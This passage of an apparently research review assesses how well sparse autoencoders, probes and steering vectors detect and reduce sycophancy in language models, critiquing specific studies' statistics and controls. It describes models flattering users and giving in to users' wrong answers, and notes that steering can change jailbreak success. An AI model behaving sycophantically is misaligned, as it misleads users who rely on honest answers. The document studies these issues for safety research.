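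$$\mathcal{L} = \langle z_{\text{expl}}, z_{\text{truth}} \rangle + \lambda \lVert z_{\text{expl}} + z_{\text{truth}} \rVert_1.$$

Minimising the first term of the loss pushes the two sets of latents apart, although the paper says the term aligns them. When latents can't be negative, the term is smallest if no latent is active in both sets. The printed loss also has no reconstruction term, so a network whose latents never fired would have the lowest possible loss, zero.

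An SAE tuned this way no longer has to describe the model's activations. Shiromani and colleagues accept that it is a specialised tool whose latents people may not be able to interpret. Tuning therefore gives up the two main advantages of an SAE, generality and readability. Anyone with enough task data to tune an SAE could use the same data to train a probe on raw activations, so the two methods should be compared directly.

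### A detector of extravagant praise

The most favourable result for SAEs comes from Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*. They started with opinion questions from users who describe themselves in detail. A model answered each question, rewrote its answer three times to be more and more sycophantic, and then rewrote the original answer three times to be less and less sycophantic.

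This produced seven levels of sycophancy. The researchers ran the replies through a public SAE for layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and kept the latents whose average activation never fell from one level to the next, moving away from neutral in either direction. They then trained linear classifiers to sort replies into sycophantic, neutral and rejecting. One classifier was a logistic regression and the other a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between classes. The table gives their accuracy in percent on familiar questions and on three new topics:

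| Classifier | Latents | Familiar | Non-US policy | Office | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Filtered | 98.3 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| SVM | All | 90.0 | 88.3 | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| Logistic regression | Filtered | 96.7 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Logistic regression | All | 98.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 90.0 |

Filtering helped on the new topics. The percentages match test sets of 60 replies, so filtering added 14 correct answers out of 180 with the SVM and six with logistic regression. The paper once calls the unfiltered version a "dense" baseline, but that version also uses SAE latents, so the table compares two ways of using a dictionary.

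In an appendix, Bohacek and colleagues checked their choice of layer 19 by training logistic regressions on raw activations to separate the same three classes. Accuracy was 95.2% at layer 19 and 97.3% at layers 13 and 15. The layer 19 result varied by about four points between splits of the data, so it is indistinguishable from the 96.7% for filtered latents. Nobody tested the raw-activation probe on the new topics, where the filter made the most difference.

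The larger problem is that these classifiers may mainly detect flattery rather than conformity to the user's beliefs. One of the most sycophantic replies begins "Dearest Supreme Being That Embodies Brilliant Intellectual Curvature". A language model rated all the replies for several traits on a scale from 0 to 4. Flattery rose from 1.20 in the neutral replies to 4.00 after a single rewrite, while conformity rose only from 1.56 to 1.68 and then fell to 0.96.

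The filtered latents followed the same pattern. Their combined activation had a correlation of 0.75 with flattery, but only 0.03 with belief conformity and 0.03 with failure to correct false assumptions. Random latents did no worse on the last two. Bohacek and colleagues conclude that their latents track sycophancy rather than surface features such as positivity, although the correlation with positive sentiment was 0.69.

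This detector therefore picks up extravagant sycophantic praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for praise and agreement are nearly perpendicular, so there is little reason to expect the detector to catch a model that politely endorses a wrong answer.

Bohacek and colleagues also used the latents for steering. Setting them to zero gave a sycophancy score of 0.33, compared with 0.43 for a difference-in-means vector on raw activations and 0.33 for an ordinary instruction not to be sycophantic. But 0.33 was the best result from ten SAE settings, whose scores ranged up to 0.48. All ten were scored on the same 50 scenarios. The results table doesn't include the score without steering, so it doesn't show how much any method helped.

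### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison needs replies from all four cells of the grid, with a separate score for the two cells in which the model agrees, to test whether a probe detects more than agreement. Bajwa and Poesio's best supervised probe had an AUROC of 0.976 on familiar subjects and 0.879 on arithmetic, which was new to it. The arithmetic score is barely above the 0.86 that a detector of agreement alone would get on their training mix, so it may reflect little more than agreement. They acknowledge that they didn't check this.

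Both probes should read the same layer, or each should use the layer where it performs best on validation data. They should also have the same label budget, which includes every labelled example used to choose latents, pick layers or tune an SAE. Both should be tested on a different kind of data from their training data.

| Study | SAE and raw activations compared | Cells filled | Same layer | Same labels | Shifted test data |
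|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Yes | One | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shiromani and colleagues | No, SAE only | Two | n/a | n/a | From neutral to pressured prompts |
| Bohacek and colleagues | In an appendix | None, opinions only | Yes | Not stated | For the SAE probe only |
| Bajwa and Poesio | No, raw activations only | Three | n/a | n/a | New subject, same wording |

Sun and colleagues aren't in the table because they tested steering rather than detection. Their main experiments also lack a comparison with a dense direction from the same contrast sets.

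The test set also has to be large enough to detect a small difference in accuracy. If the two probes disagree on 6% of replies and one is two percentage points more accurate, researchers would need about 1,200 test replies for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. None of the three SAE studies appears to have used that many for detection.

Most of the materials for a direct comparison already exist. The dataset from Vennemeyer and colleagues is large enough and separates sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. Bajwa and Poesio used part of it with Llama-3.1-8B and detected sycophancy best at layer 19. Bohacek and colleagues used a public SAE for the same layer of the same model. Someone could run the labelled replies through that SAE and train both probes. Bajwa and Poesio list an SAE comparison as future work.

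## Which tool changes sycophancy without harming truthful agreement

Even a perfect detector of sycophantic agreement might be useless for reducing it. A tool also has to reduce sycophantic agreement without reducing truthful agreement, since a model that disagrees with everybody never defers to a mistaken user but also contradicts users who are right.

### Why a good detector can be a poor lever

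A detector needs a direction along which sycophantic replies score differently from other replies. A lever needs a direction that later layers use to choose the answer. For small changes, the model's log-odds of agreeing vary roughly in proportion to the activation's component along some vector $g$, so adding $\alpha w$ to the activation changes the log-odds by

$$\alpha\,(g \cdot w).$$

A probe's AUROC depends on how well $h \cdot w$ separates the labelled examples, and fitting the probe doesn't involve $g$. Suppose two perpendicular directions each detect deference perfectly, but later layers use one to pick the answer and the other only to produce an apology. If we subtracted the apology direction, the model would still give the same wrong answer, without apologising. Something similar may explain why Genadi and colleagues' 99.6% accurate probe barely changed how often Gemma gave in.

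Steering also has to act before the model commits to an answer, when its activations may carry little information about whether it will give in. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) challenged two models on trivia questions that they had answered correctly. The models switched to a wrong answer 42% and 43% of the time. Aamir and Bin Adil then tried to predict each switch from the residual stream at the last token before the second answer.

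In a pilot with 52 replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a difference-in-means direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the replies used to compute it and 0.53 on held-out questions. With the full data, the best held-out scores were 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama-3.2-1B. The same method detected whether the user had objected with an AUROC of 1.00, so it could find a strong signal where one existed. The researchers had decided in advance not to steer with any direction that scored below 0.70, so they did no steering. Larger models may have a clearer signal, but the pilot's drop from 0.81 to 0.53 is a good reason to distrust steering directions checked only on the examples used to compute them.

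### Both sides of 25 topics

A steering direction can look selective because nobody measured what else it changed. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Matthew Buchan tested for this with 50 items, in which users took each side of 25 topics. The prompt asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to act as a friend in a casual conversation, stated the user's view and asked for a yes or no. The model answered each item 20 times.

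The model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time on seven topics, which Buchan calls sycophantic. Five were matters of taste, such as cats or dogs. The other two were whether classical music is superior to pop and whether sugar is as addictive as hard drugs. Most of these questions have no right answer, so this measure differs from sycophantic agreement with a false claim, but agreeing with both sides still shows that the model is following the user.

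To get a steering direction, Buchan averaged the layer 8 activations that preceded disagreement and subtracted the average of those that preceded agreement. Adding twice this direction changed agreement as follows, relative to its starting level:

| Topics | Example | First side | Opposite side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions with no expected preference | Cats or dogs | −92% | −75% |
| Opinions where training may favour a side | Remote or office work | −65% | −25% |
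| Common misconceptions | Whether carrots improve eyesight | −24% | −20% |
| Hard facts | The Earth is flat, or round | Already near zero | −20% |

The bottom row shows that steering harmed truthful agreement, making the model less willing to agree that the Earth is round or that the Moon landing was real. A test using only false claims would have missed this. It would also have shown no benefit on hard facts, because the unsteered model already agreed with fewer than 6% of the false claims about them.

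Buchan mainly compares the seven sycophantic topics with the correct sides of the hard facts. Agreement on the sycophantic topics started at 93% and fell by 89%, while agreement on the hard facts started at 96% and fell by 14%. The 96% baseline matches five of the six hard facts, so the comparison apparently leaves out the claim that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, where agreement started at only 55%. Across all six, agreement fell by 20%.

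Because the baseline agreement rates were so close, Buchan rejects the idea that the direction pushes equally hard towards disagreement on every statement. But similar rates can come from very different log-odds. If the model agrees with one statement with probability 0.95 and another with probability 0.999, both will get about 20 yeses out of 20. Lowering the log-odds of both by 4 reduces the first probability to 0.26 but the second only to 0.95. A uniform push could therefore produce much of the gap if the model agrees less strongly about pets than about the shape of the Earth.

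Buchan's prompt experiment suggests that the margins vary. The same direction lowered agreement with correct hard facts far more under a neutral prompt than under the casual one, although agreement started at 100% under both.

In the prompt experiment, removing the instruction to act as a friend cut agreement on three sycophantic topics from 93% to 5% without any steering, and the model still agreed with every correct hard fact. On this small set of items, rewording the prompt was easier, more effective and more selective than steering.

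### Readable but not writable?

Buchan also looked for an internal difference between the two kinds of agreement. For each kind, he took the ten main directions along which the activations vary and measured the angles $\theta_i$ between the two sets. The overlap is

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\cos^2\theta_i,$$

which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was 0.15 for the two kinds of agreement and averaged 0.32 when he split the same activations at random.

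The steering direction overlapped about equally with both subspaces, with about 31% of its squared length in the subspace for sycophantic topics and 33% in the one for facts. Buchan concludes that a difference may be readable from a model's activations without being "writable" through them.

However, the subspaces may differ because of their topics. One set of activations comes from conversations about pets, drinks and seasons, and the other from conversations about vaccines, evolution and the Moon landing. A random split puts every topic in both halves, so we would expect those halves to overlap more. Comparing two sets of opinion topics would show how much of the difference comes from subject matter alone.

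Another result in the study is better evidence of a gap between predicting agreement from activations and changing it by steering them. Activations at layer 24 still predicted agreement on new topics with an AUROC of 0.72, but steering there had almost no effect.

### What the labels leave out

Vennemeyer and colleagues used labels that separate sycophantic from truthful agreement, and changed sycophantic agreement in Qwen3-30B by 16.6 percentage points with an average side effect of about 1 point. The labels probably explain most of the difference from Buchan's result.

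Suppose again that a model has an agreement direction $a$ and a correctness direction $t$. On hard facts, Llama almost always agreed with true claims, giving $a + t$, and rejected false ones, giving $-a + t$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$(a + t) - (-a + t) = 2a.$$

Correctness cancels out, leaving only agreement. The opinion topics also contribute only agreement, because they have no correct side. A direction computed from these labels therefore lowers agreement whether the user is right or wrong. Vennemeyer and colleagues kept a correctness component in the direction by contrasting sycophantic agreement with the other replies, including genuine agreement.

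The studies also steered at different layers. Steering in Qwen became selective around layer 20, after the two kinds of agreement had separated, whereas Buchan steered Llama at layer 8. Steering at layer 16 was unselective too, so moving deeper would not necessarily have fixed the problem. The 16.6-point change was an increase in sycophantic agreement from near zero. When Vennemeyer and colleagues tried to reduce existing sycophancy on harder questions, the effect was selective but small. Neither study shows a reduction that is both large and selective.

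Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, report a more encouraging result with similar labels. They computed a sycophancy vector from about 2,000 opinion questions and used it to steer Qwen 3 32B on philosophical questions. The share of answers that sided with the user fell by 21 percentage points from 84%. The model gave the correct fact for all eight true and eight false claims, both with and without steering.

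Eight true claims are too few to rule out the harm that Buchan found. Even with no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. The grading was also lenient. An AI reviewer that was not blinded to which replies were steered checked whether the correct fact was visible, not whether the model agreed with the user, and it passed some replies that also endorsed a false premise. Part of the reduction may not depend on the vector's direction. Random vectors of the same size lowered the model's preference for the user's answer by an average of 1.10 log-odds, compared with 1.97 for the sycophancy vector.

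Kelkar and colleagues also steered with vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, which other researchers had computed without any sycophancy data. Three of these achieved on average 98% of the sycophancy vector's effect in Qwen and 68% in Gemma 2 27B. All had an absolute cosine similarity below 0.17 with the sycophancy vector, so a vector can be effective for steering even when it is nearly orthogonal to the direction derived from labelled examples.

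### Detection and steering on AxBench

The largest comparison of steering tools is *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark from Stanford University. It covers two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from public descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. The supervised methods used 144 labelled examples per concept.

For detection, each method had to recognise texts containing the concept, including among texts that used a related word in another sense. For steering, the model answered ordinary requests while the method tried to bring the concept into the reply. A language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), following the request ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

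$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

or zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give nothing.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
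| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. In the prompting method used here, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

The difference in means and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference in means steered more than twice as well. Using labels to choose the SAE latent made detection much better and steering slightly worse. The direction trained both to separate examples and to influence the model's text detected concepts no better than an ordinary probe, but its steering score was over five times as high.

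AxBench is therefore strong evidence that detection scores poorly predict how well a method steers. It is weaker evidence against SAEs, because the concepts came from automatic descriptions, which often focus on particular words and may be wrong. A latent with the wrong description would fail even if it was good at steering something else.

### The rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen tried to fix the descriptions. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with labels such as "baseball", and ran them through Gemma-2-9B and a wide Gemma Scope dictionary. They treated each latent as a detector that flagged a post if the latent fired on a large enough share of its tokens. They matched latents to tags by F1, adjusted so that rare and common tags were comparable. Then they dropped rare tags and latents with little predicted effect on the output, and kept the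 50 best matches.

Steering clamped each latent at its own strength, chosen by cross-validation on 20 requests. Latents from several forums scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench. Prompting also improved with the new labels and still scored higher.

The LoRA figure came from the original benchmark, which used harder concepts, so the near-tie may overstate how well the latents performed. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, whereas AxBench says it chose the strength for each concept. Tuning the strength for each latent probably helps, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not test its effect separately. They have better evidence for the effect of supervision, because the latents their pipeline selected still steered better than random ones when they kept the public descriptions.

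That kind of supervision doesn't show whether a developer could find a latent that steers sycophancy. AxBench starts with a concept and looks for a latent, as that developer would have to. The pipeline instead searches many tags and latents and keeps the pairs that match best, so it shows only that some latents steer some concepts well. Jørgensen and Hansen also had little success steering Llama-3.1-8B, the model used in several of the sycophancy studies.

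Neither study rewards an intervention for changing behaviour only where it should. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a user asks how to say "good evening" in French. With an alcohol latent clamped, the model answers correctly and then advises the user to drink responsibly. The reply scores 1.5 out of 2 because the benchmark rewards bringing the concept into a conversation where it doesn't belong. A sycophancy intervention needs to do nearly the opposite by removing a behaviour where it is unwarranted and changing nothing elsewhere.

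### SAE steering and true claims

Two SAE studies have steered sycophancy directly. Sun and colleagues steered with addressivity latents but did not measure whether the model still agreed with users who were right.

Bohacek and colleagues scored replies for emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. Their best SAE setting beat a supervised vector, but scores varied so much across scenarios that the gap is only about two standard errors if the errors are independent. The choice of latents seemed to matter, since the best setting scored 0.33 (lower is better), while latents chosen from a simple contrast between two kinds of reply scored 0.45 and 0.47.

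The scoring also doesn't measure whether a reply makes sense. In the paper's example of successful steering, a liberal politician asks whether offensive speech is (A) a major problem or (B) not a problem, and the steered model picks "C". This avoids siding with the user but isn't a better answer. Because the questions concern opinions, a model that had become reluctant to agree with anything would also score well.

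A limited search found no test of SAE steering that measures agreement with true claims as well as false ones. Buchan lists SAE latents among the methods that might pass the dual-stance test but did not try them. There is no particular reason to expect a latent to pass just because it came from an SAE. If the latent represents agreement in general, clamping it to zero should have much the same effect as intervening on Buchan's direction.

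### Whether sycophancy and refusal share latents

Steering against sycophancy could also change how a model handles harmful requests. Buchan cites work by Li and others in which steering vectors for apparently harmless behaviours, including sycophancy, changed how often jailbreaks succeeded. The effect depended on how closely each vector aligned with the model's refusal direction.

A forum study of Llama-3.1-8B tested whether refusal and sycophancy share SAE latents. For refusal, the researcher compared harmful requests with harmless ones. For sycophancy, he compared exam questions with and without a sentence saying that three other AIs had agreed on a wrong answer. At each layer from 7 to 25, he kept the latents whose decoder directions were closest to the difference in means. He then estimated how much each latent contributed to the output by moving it gradually from its value on one prompt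 to its value on the other and adding up the effects.

The strongest refusal latents were around layer 11 and the strongest sycophancy latents around layer 18. No latent was among the leading ones for both behaviours. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to change sycophancy alone, but the comparison was narrow. In the published results, only five layers had influential latents for both behaviours, with at most nine for either one. The method also made overlap less likely, because it drew each behaviour's candidates from the latents nearest to that behaviour's direction.

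Separate latents could still interfere with each other, because their decoder directions may overlap and feature splitting can divide something two behaviours share into a separate latent for each. Settling this would require suppressing the sycophancy latents and counting refusals, which the researcher planned to do next.
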